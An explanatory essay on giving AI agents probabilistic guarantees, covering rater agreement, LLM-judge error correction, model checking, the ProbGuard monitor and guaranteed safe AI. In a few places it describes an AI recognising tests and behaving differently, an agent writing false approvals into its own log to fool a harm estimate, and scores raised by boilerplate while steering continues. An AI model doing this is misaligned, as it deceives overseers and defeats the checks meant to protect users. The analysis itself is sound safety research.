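Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for the scores, and they discourage anyone from treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency. But a guarantee built on the scores, like one built on bits of power, would give developers an incentive to raise them. A developer could recover all six points lost to the three missing statements by adding a standard paragraph to the end of each reply, while the assistant went on steering people as before. Ratings can still be useful evidence, provided the developer hasn't trained the agent on the same rubric and an outsider does the final check with new queries.

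### How far raters agree

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the disagreement observed among the raters, and *D_e* is the disagreement expected if ratings were matched to records at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people read 1,000 weeks of the personal agent's records. Each flags ten weeks as violations, and five of those weeks are the same. They give the same verdict on 99% of the weeks, but alpha is only about 0.5, because they differ on 10 weeks and would have differed on about 20 if each had flagged ten at random.

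Researchers often call an alpha of 0.80 or more high agreement and anything below 0.67 poor. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists' work, uses these thresholds. By that standard, people agree poorly about agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 of the responses, with about five ratings per response. Alpha averaged 0.320 between one person and the mean of the others, and was 0.583 between o3 and the mean human score. Pairs of model raters agreed better, with alphas of 0.718 to 0.797.

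Sturgeon and colleagues take the gap between 0.583 and 0.320 as support for model raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common flaw in such comparisons: they compare the model with an average of several people, which is stable, but compare each person with other individuals. HumanAgencyBench largely avoids this flaw because it also compares each person with an average. When He and colleagues made a similar matched comparison on three sets of software ratings, the best model raters from the original studies fell below the human baseline. The result for agency may therefore reflect hurried or inexpert crowdworkers more than a skilled model, and Sturgeon and colleagues mention the workers' limited time and knowledge. They also expect model raters to improve, but He and colleagues found no consistent gain from three newer models, including Claude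 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Matching the average rating is a strange goal when raters are divided. If half the raters give a response 10 points and half give it 0, a model that gives it 5 matches the mean exactly but is 5 points away from every rater.

Alpha also can't be converted into an error in the violation rate. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, alpha doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random error. A rater who misses half of all violations and a rater who raises false alarms could have the same alpha, but the first lowers the measured violation rate and the second raises it.

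### What rater errors do to a violation rate

Two numbers describe a rater's errors. Sensitivity, *S*, is the share of real violations that the rater flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless records that the rater flags anyway. If the true violation rate is *r*, the flagged records consist of *S* × *r* real violations and *f* × (1 − *r*) false alarms, so the observed rate *p* is:

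$$p = S\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

If the personal agent has a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what a 0.99 guarantee allows, then 100 of 100,000 user-weeks contain a violation. A rater with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of those weeks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1.09%, so the agent fails even though its true rate is well within the 1% limit. Eleven in twelve flagged weeks are harmless. With this rater, even a perfect agent would have an observed rate of 1%.

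Now suppose an agent has a true violation rate of 1.5%, and the rater never raises a false alarm but misses half the violations. The rater flags 750 of the 1,500 bad weeks, so the observed rate is 0.75% and the bad agent passes.

When violations are rare, false positives distort the observed violation rate more than missed violations do. Nearly all the records are harmless, so a false-positive rate of 1% adds almost a full percentage point to the observed rate, while a sensitivity of 90% lowers it by only a tenth of the true rate. A rater that is right 99% of the time is not accurate enough to check a 0.99 guarantee, because its error rate is as large as the 1% violation rate the guarantee allows.

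### Correcting for the errors

If *S* and *f* are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{p - f}{S - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the two cases above, it gives the correct answers of (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1% and 0.75% / 0.5 = 1.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model raters and adds a confidence interval. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals based on raw ratings almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

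Analysts have to estimate *S* and *f* from a sample of records that people have labelled. If people label 1,000 weeks as harmless and the model rater flags ten of them, the estimate of *f* is 1%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With an observed rate of 1.09%, the low end of that range gives a corrected rate of about 0.7% and the high end gives a negative one. Analysts usually report negative results as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so in a study of scientific reviews. The model had wrongly matched three of 94 labelled pairs, so any observed share below 3.2% became zero. A corrected violation rate of zero may therefore mean that violations occurred but the rater was too noisy to detect them.

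Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it takes labelled violations. At a true rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen weeks to find 100 violations, and by then they would have measured the rate without a model. A formula from Lee and colleagues shows that the problem extends to higher rates. Suppose a model rater is right 99% of the time on both violations and harmless records, and has an unlimited supply of records to rate. If people label a random sample, using their labels to correct the model estimates the rate better than counting the labelled violations only when the true rate is above about 1.04%. An agent that meets a 0.99 guarantee has a true rate of at most 1%, which is below that threshold.

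The solution is to collect violations deliberately, for instance by staging them. The correction still works because the labelled sample doesn't need to contain violations in the same proportion as real use. However, the rater must be equally likely to detect staged and real violations. If staged ones are easier to spot, the estimated sensitivity will be too high and the corrected violation rate too low.

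The same condition applies when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies raters whose errors depend on which model they are rating. The key quantity is Youden's *J*, or *S* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one rater had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using one model's error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The correction divides by *J*, so it magnifies any mismatch when *J* is small. A new version of the personal agent that words its requests differently would need a new labelled sample.

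Recent methods for scarce labels include prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and model verdicts on the labelled sample to the model's observed rate. Fiedler finds it steadier than Rogan and Gladen's correction when *J* is low, but Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if violations are more common in the labelled sample than in the records to be rated. That would rule out simply adding staged violations to the labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates *r*, *S* and *f* together, keeping *S* and *f* within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. A version that allows the rater's accuracy to vary between groups of records cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest rival method, with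 the largest gains when labels were few.

For a pass-or-fail decision, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the observed rate. The mark starts at 1.89%, the observed rate for an agent that violates its rule in exactly 1% of weeks when *S* is 90% and *f* is 1%. It is then lowered to allow for uncertainty about the rater. With 100 labelled violations, 1,000 labelled harmless weeks and 100,000 rated weeks, the formula gives a mark of about 1.37% to keep the risk of passing a bad agent near 5%. The good agent, with an observed rate of 1.09%, now passes. For the rater that misses half the violations, the mark is at most 0.5%, so the bad agent fails with an observed rate of 0.75%. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. They also point out that "statistical validity should not be conflated with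 objective moral correctness" and that the certificate inherits any bias in the human labels.

### Whether the ratings measure agency

Even a perfectly corrected result only measures the rate of whatever the rubric describes. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the rubric's preamble or reordered its deductions, o3 gave nearly the same scores, with alphas around 0.9, but this consistency doesn't establish construct validity, because a rater can apply a bad rubric just as consistently.

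Models that do well on one of the six behaviours often don't do well on the others, which suggests that the six don't all reflect one quality. GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% on leaving people's values alone and 3.5% on leaving them their decisions. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on leaving people's values alone. Sturgeon and colleagues explain that some of the behaviours amount to following the user's instructions and others to resisting them. That may well be true of agency, but it makes the average depend on how many behaviours of each kind the designers include. They began with eight and dropped one called "follow instructions" because it was hard to automate realistically. Keeping it would probably have favoured more compliant models.

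Some individual queries are debatable too. In one, the designer of a city's subway will use only even numbers, and so wants to buy ten trains for $75 million when nine for $72 million would be enough. An assistant that raises unsolicited counterarguments loses points for manipulating the user's values, but many people would think someone spending a city's money should hear those counterarguments. Sturgeon and colleagues also concede that a companion chatbot would lose points for agreeing to a relationship its user had knowingly chosen.

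The ratings don't show whether anyone ended up with more control over their life. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for instance in education, to find out what effects the behaviours have. A narrow question such as "did the user approve this payment?" has fewer problems of this kind, because a correct answer shows whether rule A1 was met. But approval may not be a good enough stand-in for agency.

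### Mistakes and real disagreement

A rater who overlooks a cancellation has made a mistake, and will change the verdict when someone points to the message. But two raters may both read "yes, sort it out" carefully and still disagree about whether it covered the payment, and rereading it won't settle the disagreement.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates lapses of attention from real differences in how people understand the question. It also notes that the form distorts ratings when a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and suggests letting raters mark every answer they would accept. In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, when more than one answer could be right, the standard way of choosing a model rater selected one that performed 34% worse than the best choice.

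Real disagreement among raters can decide whether an agent passes. Suppose a large panel reads 1,000 weeks of the personal agent's records without making any mistakes. Everyone sees a violation in five of the weeks, 40% of the panel see one in another fifteen, and nobody sees one in the rest. If a violation is whatever most people would call one, the rate is 0.5% and the agent meets a 0.99 requirement. If agreement from a third of people is enough, the rate is 2% and the agent fails. Panel members judging alone would report 1.1% on average.

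We can't use Rogan and Gladen's correction to choose between these figures, because sensitivity and false-positive rate both presuppose a right answer for each record, and the fifteen disputed weeks don't have one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that people don't disagree or that an agreed procedure has resolved any disagreement. Letting the model abstain when it is unsure doesn't help either. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) can limit the share of wrong verdicts among those a model gives, but they calibrate the limit on factual questions with known answers.

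Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off a policy decision. For the personal agent, both the cut-off and the choice of panel belong in the predicate φ, along with the 24 hours. The user has the strongest claim to be on the panel, since the affairs are theirs. But if Mitelut and colleagues are right that an agent can gradually change what people want, the user's verdict is also the one the agent can most easily influence.

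## Calculating the probability from a model of the agent

With a mathematical model of the agent, an analyst can calculate the probability of future violations over a week or a year before anyone gives the agent a bank login, whereas raters can count violations only after they happen. The usual model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the others in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones.

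A very small chain for the personal agent could look like this, with illustrative figures. Each step is one consequential action, so a day has 20 steps.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In order | In order | 0.98 |
| In order | Unreviewed action | 0.02 |
| Unreviewed action | In order | 0.95 |
| Unreviewed action | Violation | 0.05 |
| Violation | Violation | 1 |

While things are in order, the user has approved or been notified of everything the agent is about to do. An unreviewed action is a pending action that the user has neither approved nor been notified of. A final check stops it 95% of the time. Otherwise the agent breaks rule A1, and the chain stays in "violation" permanently.

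### Stating the requirement in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, is a language for stating requirements on such a chain. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, labels such as *violation* that are true or false in each state. "Not" and "and" combine them. Three further operators describe a path, meaning one possible sequence of states:

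- **X** *a* ("next") holds if *a* is true at the next step.
- *a* **U** *b* ("until") holds if *b* becomes true at some point and *a* is true at every step before that. Adding a limit, as in *a* **U**^≤k *b*, requires *b* within *k* steps.
- **G** *a* ("always") holds if *a* is true at every step, and **G**^≤k *a* if it is true for the next *k* steps. This is shorthand, because *a* is always true exactly when "true until not *a*" fails.

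The probability operator **P** turns a statement about paths into a statement about a state. P≥0.99 [ψ] is true in a state if the paths from there that satisfy ψ (psi) have a total probability of at least 0.99. The probability of a path's first few steps is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so the chance of going straight from "in order" to a violation in two steps is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The one-week claim about the personal agent becomes:

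$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,\big[\,G^{\le 140}\ \neg\, violation\,\big]$$

This has the same form as the guarantee set out at the start, but it has no confidence level because the calculation treats the numbers in the chain as known.

PCTL developed from an older logic, CTL, which can express only that some path has a property or that all paths do. Knowing that some paths in this chain avoid a violation for ever and others don't is little help to a buyer. The path on which everything stays in order for ever exists, but its probability is zero.

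### Solving for the probability

A model checker calculates the probability by working backwards from the horizon. Let *a_k* be the chance of no violation in the next *k* steps starting from "in order", and *b_k* the same chance starting from "unreviewed action". With no steps left, both are 1. For every further step:

$$a_k = 0.98\,a_{k-1} + 0.02\,b_{k-1} \qquad b_k = 0.95\,a_{k-1}$$

After one step *a* is still 1 and *b* is 0.95. After two, *a* is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.999. Carrying on gives:

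| Horizon | Chance of no violation, from "in order" |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.991 |
| 11 steps | 0.990 |
| 12 steps | 0.989 |
| 140 steps (a week) | 0.87 |
| 1,000 steps (50 days) | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0 |

The agent's probability of avoiding a violation drops below 0.99 at the twelfth step, before its first day is over. For the last row, the model checker leaves out the step counter and solves *a* = 0.98*a* + 0.02*b* together with *b* = 0.95*a*. Substituting gives *a* = 0.999*a*, so *a* is 0, which means a violation is certain eventually. It takes 1,020 steps on average.

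In any finite chain where a lasting violation can be reached from every state, the probability of such a violation over unlimited time is 1, however small the individual transition probabilities. A guarantee without a time limit is possible only if the agent can reach states from which no violation can follow.

The designers can also use the model to work out what they would have to change. To meet 0.99 over a week, they could improve only the final check until it misses about 0.36% of unreviewed actions instead of 5%, a target they could not have found by testing alone.

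### Leaving some choices open

In a Markov chain, every transition must have a probability, including those that depend on what the user does. If there is no reliable estimate for some of these probabilities, the modeller can use a Markov decision process, in which a state can have several options, each with its own probabilities. The model checker then calculates the best and worst cases by taking the most or least favourable option at every step.

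Suppose the final check is the user glancing at a phone, and it stops 95% of unreviewed actions when the user is attentive but only 80% when the user is distracted. No one knows how often the user is distracted. The chance of no violation is then between 0.965 and 0.991 over 10 steps, and between 0.58 and 0.87 over a week. These ranges cover every pattern of attention and distraction, including one where the user is always distracted at the worst moment. They are not confidence intervals, and they give no reason to think the true value is near the middle. A guarantee to the user would have to use the lower figure.

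### Learning the chain from an agent's behaviour

The monitor in *ProbGuard* learns a Markov chain, including its transition probabilities, from records of an agent's behaviour and uses it to warn of violations before they happen.

Experts first choose the predicates that matter for safety. In a household example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set time. Each combination of true and false is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states and ten give up to 1,024. The experts also rule out impossible moves between states, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

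The developers then run the agent, translate each run into a sequence of these states, called a trace, and count the moves between them. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so that move gets a probability of about 17%.

A violation that never occurred in the traces would get a probability of zero, which is unsafe to assume. The method can correct this by adding one imaginary observation of every possible move. If the personal agent's traces contained 40 unreviewed actions and the final check stopped them all, the estimated chance of a violation would be 1 in 42.

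Deadlines need extra states in the model. For a rule that a car must set off within ten seconds of a green light, the developers add a countdown that starts when the light changes and leads to a violation if it runs out. The same method would work for the 24-hour deadline in rule A1.

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, after which the agent chooses its next action again.

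### Results for household agents and driving

The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
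| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With warnings, the agent completed about as many tasks as with the loosest stopping rule, but had half as many unsafe runs. It had 65% fewer unsafe runs than with no monitor, and completed 80% as many tasks.

Setting θ does not guarantee the user that probability of satisfaction. With warnings at θ = 0.9, 14% of runs were still unsafe, more than the 10% one might expect. The agent can disregard a warning, which is only text in its prompt. The chain also describes an agent that receives no warnings, so its predictions may be wrong once warnings begin. Under the strictest setting, the agent completed about one task in ten and 2.6% of runs were still unsafe, so none of the settings would meet a 0.99 requirement. The developers also compared the monitor with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules one action at a time. The monitor used 12%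 fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the comparison includes no figure for safety.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. The developers ran it in simulation through seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and measured how far in advance the monitor raised an alarm. They also simulated safe drives to count false alarms.

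| Threshold θ | Shortest and longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 and 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 and 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 and 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms. It gave at least six seconds' warning in four of the seven scenarios and less than a second in the other three.

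The baseline was REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, using quantities such as speed or distance. At its loosest setting, it gave no advance warning in three scenarios. At its strictest setting, it warned earlier than the new monitor at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The developers give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so these figures don't show which monitor is better.

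### How many traces a certificate would need

All the chains in these experiments came from only 30 traces for each driving scenario and each household task. The developers chose this small number to find out whether the warnings would be useful, and they don't claim to have certified the chains.

To certify a chain for a given δ and ε (here the error of the estimate), they use a condition from earlier work by Bazille and colleagues, which every state *i* must meet:

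$$n_i \ \ge\ (1.1\,B)^2 \cdot \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta'} \left[\frac14 - \left(\max_j\left|\frac12 - \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\right| - \frac23\,\varepsilon\right)^2\right]$$

- *n_i* is the number of times the traces visit state *i*, and *n_ij* is how often they go from there to state *j*.
- δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, so that the risks of error for all the states add up to at most δ.
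- *B*, the conditioning number, measures how much a small error in the individual moves can grow by the time it reaches the final probability.

Without the factor containing *B*, this would be an ordinary condition for estimating a frequency from a sample. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, household chains had a *B* between 1 and 481 and needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. For driving, *B* was between 10 million and 100 million, and the condition squares it, so the number of traces needed is impractically large.

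This happens because a car's state, as the predicates describe it, almost never changes. The chain stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves have a probability below 1 in 100,000. When moves are this rare, tiny errors in their estimated probabilities can greatly change the result. Suppose that at each step a car has a 0.00005 probability of leaving a state for a crash and the same probability of leaving it for safety. The chance that it eventually crashes is 50%. If the probability of leaving for a crash is actually 0.00009, and the probability of leaving for safety is unchanged, the chance of a crash is 64%.

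For driving, the developers therefore leave out the imaginary observations and accept a weaker guarantee that covers only the one property the monitor checks. This guarantee needs 185 to 1,016 traces, 6 to 34 times as many as they used.

Even with enough traces, the certificate would be too coarse for an ethical guarantee. With ε at 0.1, the true probability could be 0.89 when the calculated one is 0.99. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take tens of times as many traces, because the number needed grows roughly with 1/ε². Learning a chain doesn't obviously save any testing either, since running the agent 185 times and counting the safe runs would also give the probability of a safe run to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The chain's advantage is that it can give a warning partway through a run.

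More traces can't correct a poor choice of states. If the personal agent's user has ignored the last five notices, they probably won't read the sixth, but a chain whose states record only whether a notice went out gives every notice the same chance of being read. The developers acknowledge that their bounds don't cover this kind of error.

Few researchers have tried this approach on agents. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 are based on temporal logic but only one, *ProbGuard*, models safety probabilistically. They rate the certainty of the evidence for *ProbGuard*'s early warnings as "Very Low", their lowest grade, because the evidence comes from one study in two narrow domains. A repeat of their search in September 2026 found some studies that the original had missed, including AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs.

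### The case for relying on a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that for dangerous systems there is no adequate alternative to using a model, and that testing alone is not enough. Testers can show that a system fails, but they may miss failures that users find at once. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Any estimate from tests also assumes that real use will resemble the tests. That assumption is weakest over long periods, against attackers, and for an AI that can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper compares the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers have a theory of structures.

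Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect, without examining the billions of numbers inside the AI.

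Dalrymple and colleagues rank each part on a scale of rigour. For specifications, level 1 is the judgement of a pool of people. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and HumanAgencyBench belongs roughly there. Level 3 is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as rule A1. Level 7, the highest, is a complete specification of everything people might want in every context. For a strong guarantee, they consider a verifier adequate only if it can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has left unchecked.

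They also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, and want the guarantee to account for that. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the agent is safe over *n* steps in the model supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that it is safe in the world. For the personal agent, a model that is wrong once in 10,000 actions would lower the guaranteed probability of safety over a week from 1 to about 0.986, which is below 0.99.

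### A bound when nobody knows which model is right

That formula needs a limit on the model's errors, which someone has to supply. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound that doesn't depend on choosing one model. They consider a set of theories that are all compatible with the evidence. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of an action's risk may give too low a figure if only the correct theory predicts harm. Using the highest estimate can't underestimate the risk, because the correct theory's estimate is in the set.

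The method weights each theory by its plausibility. The weight starts from a prior, set before any data, and rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts what happens. The method then ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk estimate among the theories kept is never below the true risk. This result doesn't require the data to be independent samples from a fixed distribution. For data that are, they also prove a simpler result, that after enough observations the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted risk will not underestimate the risk. The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed.

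In the earlier example of the message "yes, sort it out", suppose there are three theories of how often this user writes it without meaning to approve a payment: 0.1% of the time, 1% and 30%. After some months of data, their weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The weighted average risk is 1.8%, so an agent with a limit of 2% would pay. With α at 0.01, the method keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 30%, so the agent would ask. With α at 0.1, it discards the third theory and estimates the risk at 1%, which would let the agent pay. But if the three theories had equal prior weights and δ is 0.05, the proof requires α to be below about 0.017, so it doesn't support the 1% estimate.

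With more theories, α must be much smaller for the proof to hold, which makes the method more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward set off an explosion and ended the game. The 1,024 candidate theories had equal prior weights, so a δ of 0.05 would require an α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the method blocked almost every action, and the player had few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The proven bound was therefore too cautious to be much use in this game, and the useful settings had no strong guarantee.

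Three assumptions matter particularly for an ethical requirement. First, the true theory must be among the candidates. Second, the bound applies to a single decision, not to a whole run. Third, the data must record harm correctly. A theory of when the agent breaks rule A1 and a theory of when the log shows a breach make the same predictions until the log is wrong. From then on, the evidence favours the theory about the log. An agent that can write approvals into its own log could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration and counting interference with the record as harm, so that the agent avoids even the first interference. They leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can calculate with, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

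### The objection that the number is only about the model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that its proofs apply to a model rather than to the world. They give the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which engineers proved free of certain kinds of design errors without proving that the rover would land. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the framework only replaces one problem with another, since its supporters must now show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

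*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the framework's supporters, argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. If a model allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for much that couldn't, then whatever is safe in the model is safe in the world. The same reasoning applies to the Markov decision process with an attentive or distracted user, as long as no real user is worse than the distracted one.

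Such a model also rules out harmless things. One disputed proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove each sequence safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A simpler test for viruses, suggested in reply, is to check whether any protein in the sequence could let a virus enter a human cell. The reply includes the caveat that this test would also block some useful gene therapies.

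Software can also watch for the model's mistakes by comparing its predictions with what happens, and hand over to a simpler, more cautious system when they differ. The verifier then only has to show that the cautious system could still recover during the next few steps, which is much easier than proving safety for a year. This suits a power grid, where an operator can return the voltage to normal, better than it suits rule A1, because a sent letter can't be recalled.

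Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more generally, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But an auditor can't use a model hidden inside an AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. Their solution is to leave human choices open, as in a decision process. Rapid progress in automated proof makes the verifier's work easier, but it doesn't show that the model or the specification is right.

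Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is open to the same objection as the model. A calculated probability of 0.99 for rule A1 would apply to approvals and notices, not agency.

The reply concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Both limits apply to the personal agent, because it works in ordinary language for one person. Its designers could still guarantee parts of its behavior. For example, they could send payments to the bank through a small program that releases each one only after the user has pressed a button showing the exact amount and recipient. They could prove that program correct, and the proof would hold whatever the language model did and whatever the user wrote. Treating every ambiguous message as a refusal is a true but inexact model of the user, and it makes the agent ask more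 often. The proof could not establish that the user reads the amount before pressing the button.

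## Choosing actions under a limit on the chance of violation

A designer can also build the probability limit into the way an agent chooses its actions. The agent then looks for the cheapest plan among those that keep the risk of a violation low enough:

$$\min_{x}\ \text{cost}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(f(x,w)\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

Here, *x* is what the agent decides, *w* is whatever it can't control, and *f(x, w)* ≤ 0 means that the condition holds. The requirement on the right is called a chance constraint. Charnes and colleagues formulated the first problem of this kind in 1958, according to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019). Engineers now use the method for power grids, chemical plants and water supplies.

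Lowering the chance of violation usually means doing worse on the agent's objective, so an agent that optimises that objective will tend to use up its whole allowance. If ε is 1%, its chance of violation will tend to be close to 1%.

### A margin for late notices

Rule A1 lets the personal agent act 24 hours after the user has been told. Suppose notices reach the user's phone late, and the delay follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The agent gets no delivery receipts and already allows for the average delay, so it only has to decide how many extra hours to wait. While it waits, offers lapse and late fees build up.

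To keep the chance of acting too early at 1%, the agent needs a margin that the delay exceeds only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is 2.33 standard deviations, or 4.7 hours. In general, the margin is σΦ⁻¹(1 − ε), where σ is the standard deviation, ε is the allowed chance of acting too early, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This turns the chance constraint into an ordinary inequality, "wait at least 4.7 extra hours", which a very small program can enforce.

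Few chance constraints are this easy to solve. Geng and Xie think a single condition with normally distributed uncertainty may be the only easy case. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

The 4.7 hours also limit the risk for each notice separately. If all 20 of the day's actions rely on notices and the delays are independent, the chance that every notice arrives in time is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so almost one day in five would contain a violation. A guarantee for the whole day needs a joint chance constraint, under which the probability that all 20 conditions hold must be at least 0.99.

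### Dividing a risk budget

The usual way to handle a joint constraint is to split it. Let *V_i* be the event that notice *i* arrives too late. Boole's inequality states that:

$$P(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } V_N)\ \le\ P(V_1)+P(V_2)+\dots+P(V_N)$$

The right side can't be smaller, because it counts a day with two late notices twice. So if each notice has its own limit *ε_i*, and these limits add up to no more than ε, the joint constraint holds. The total ε is a risk budget. With an even split over *N* steps, as Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out, the required probability per step approaches 1 very quickly as *N* grows. For the personal agent it works out like this:

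| Promise of 0.99 for | Risk per notice | Margin in standard deviations | Margin in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each notice | 1% | 2.33 | 4.7 |
| A day (20 notices) | 0.05% | 3.29 | 6.6 |
| A week (140 notices) | 0.007% | 3.80 | 7.6 |
| A year (7,300 notices) | 0.00014% | 4.69 | 9.4 |

The agent can apparently extend its promise from one notice to a whole year by waiting five hours longer. Five hours is enough only because the normal distribution makes very long delays extremely rare, and they may be more common on real phones.

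How much unnecessary caution the split adds depends on whether violations tend to coincide. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) examines the possibilities. If no two violations can happen together, the split adds none. If violations are independent, it adds very little: with 20 notices at 0.05% each, the true risk for the day is 0.995% instead of 1%. The worst case is when one violation always brings all the others with it. If the agent sends all 20 notices in one message, they are late together or not at all, so the true risk is only 0.05%, a twentieth of the limit, and a margin of 4.7 hours would have been enough.

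The shares don't have to be equal. Ono and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants the fastest route round a track with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner. Suppose one of the personal agent's 20 actions is a discounted booking that will soon lapse, and the other 19 can wait. Giving half the risk budget to the booking cuts its margin from 6.6 hours to 5.2 and raises the other margins only to 6.9.

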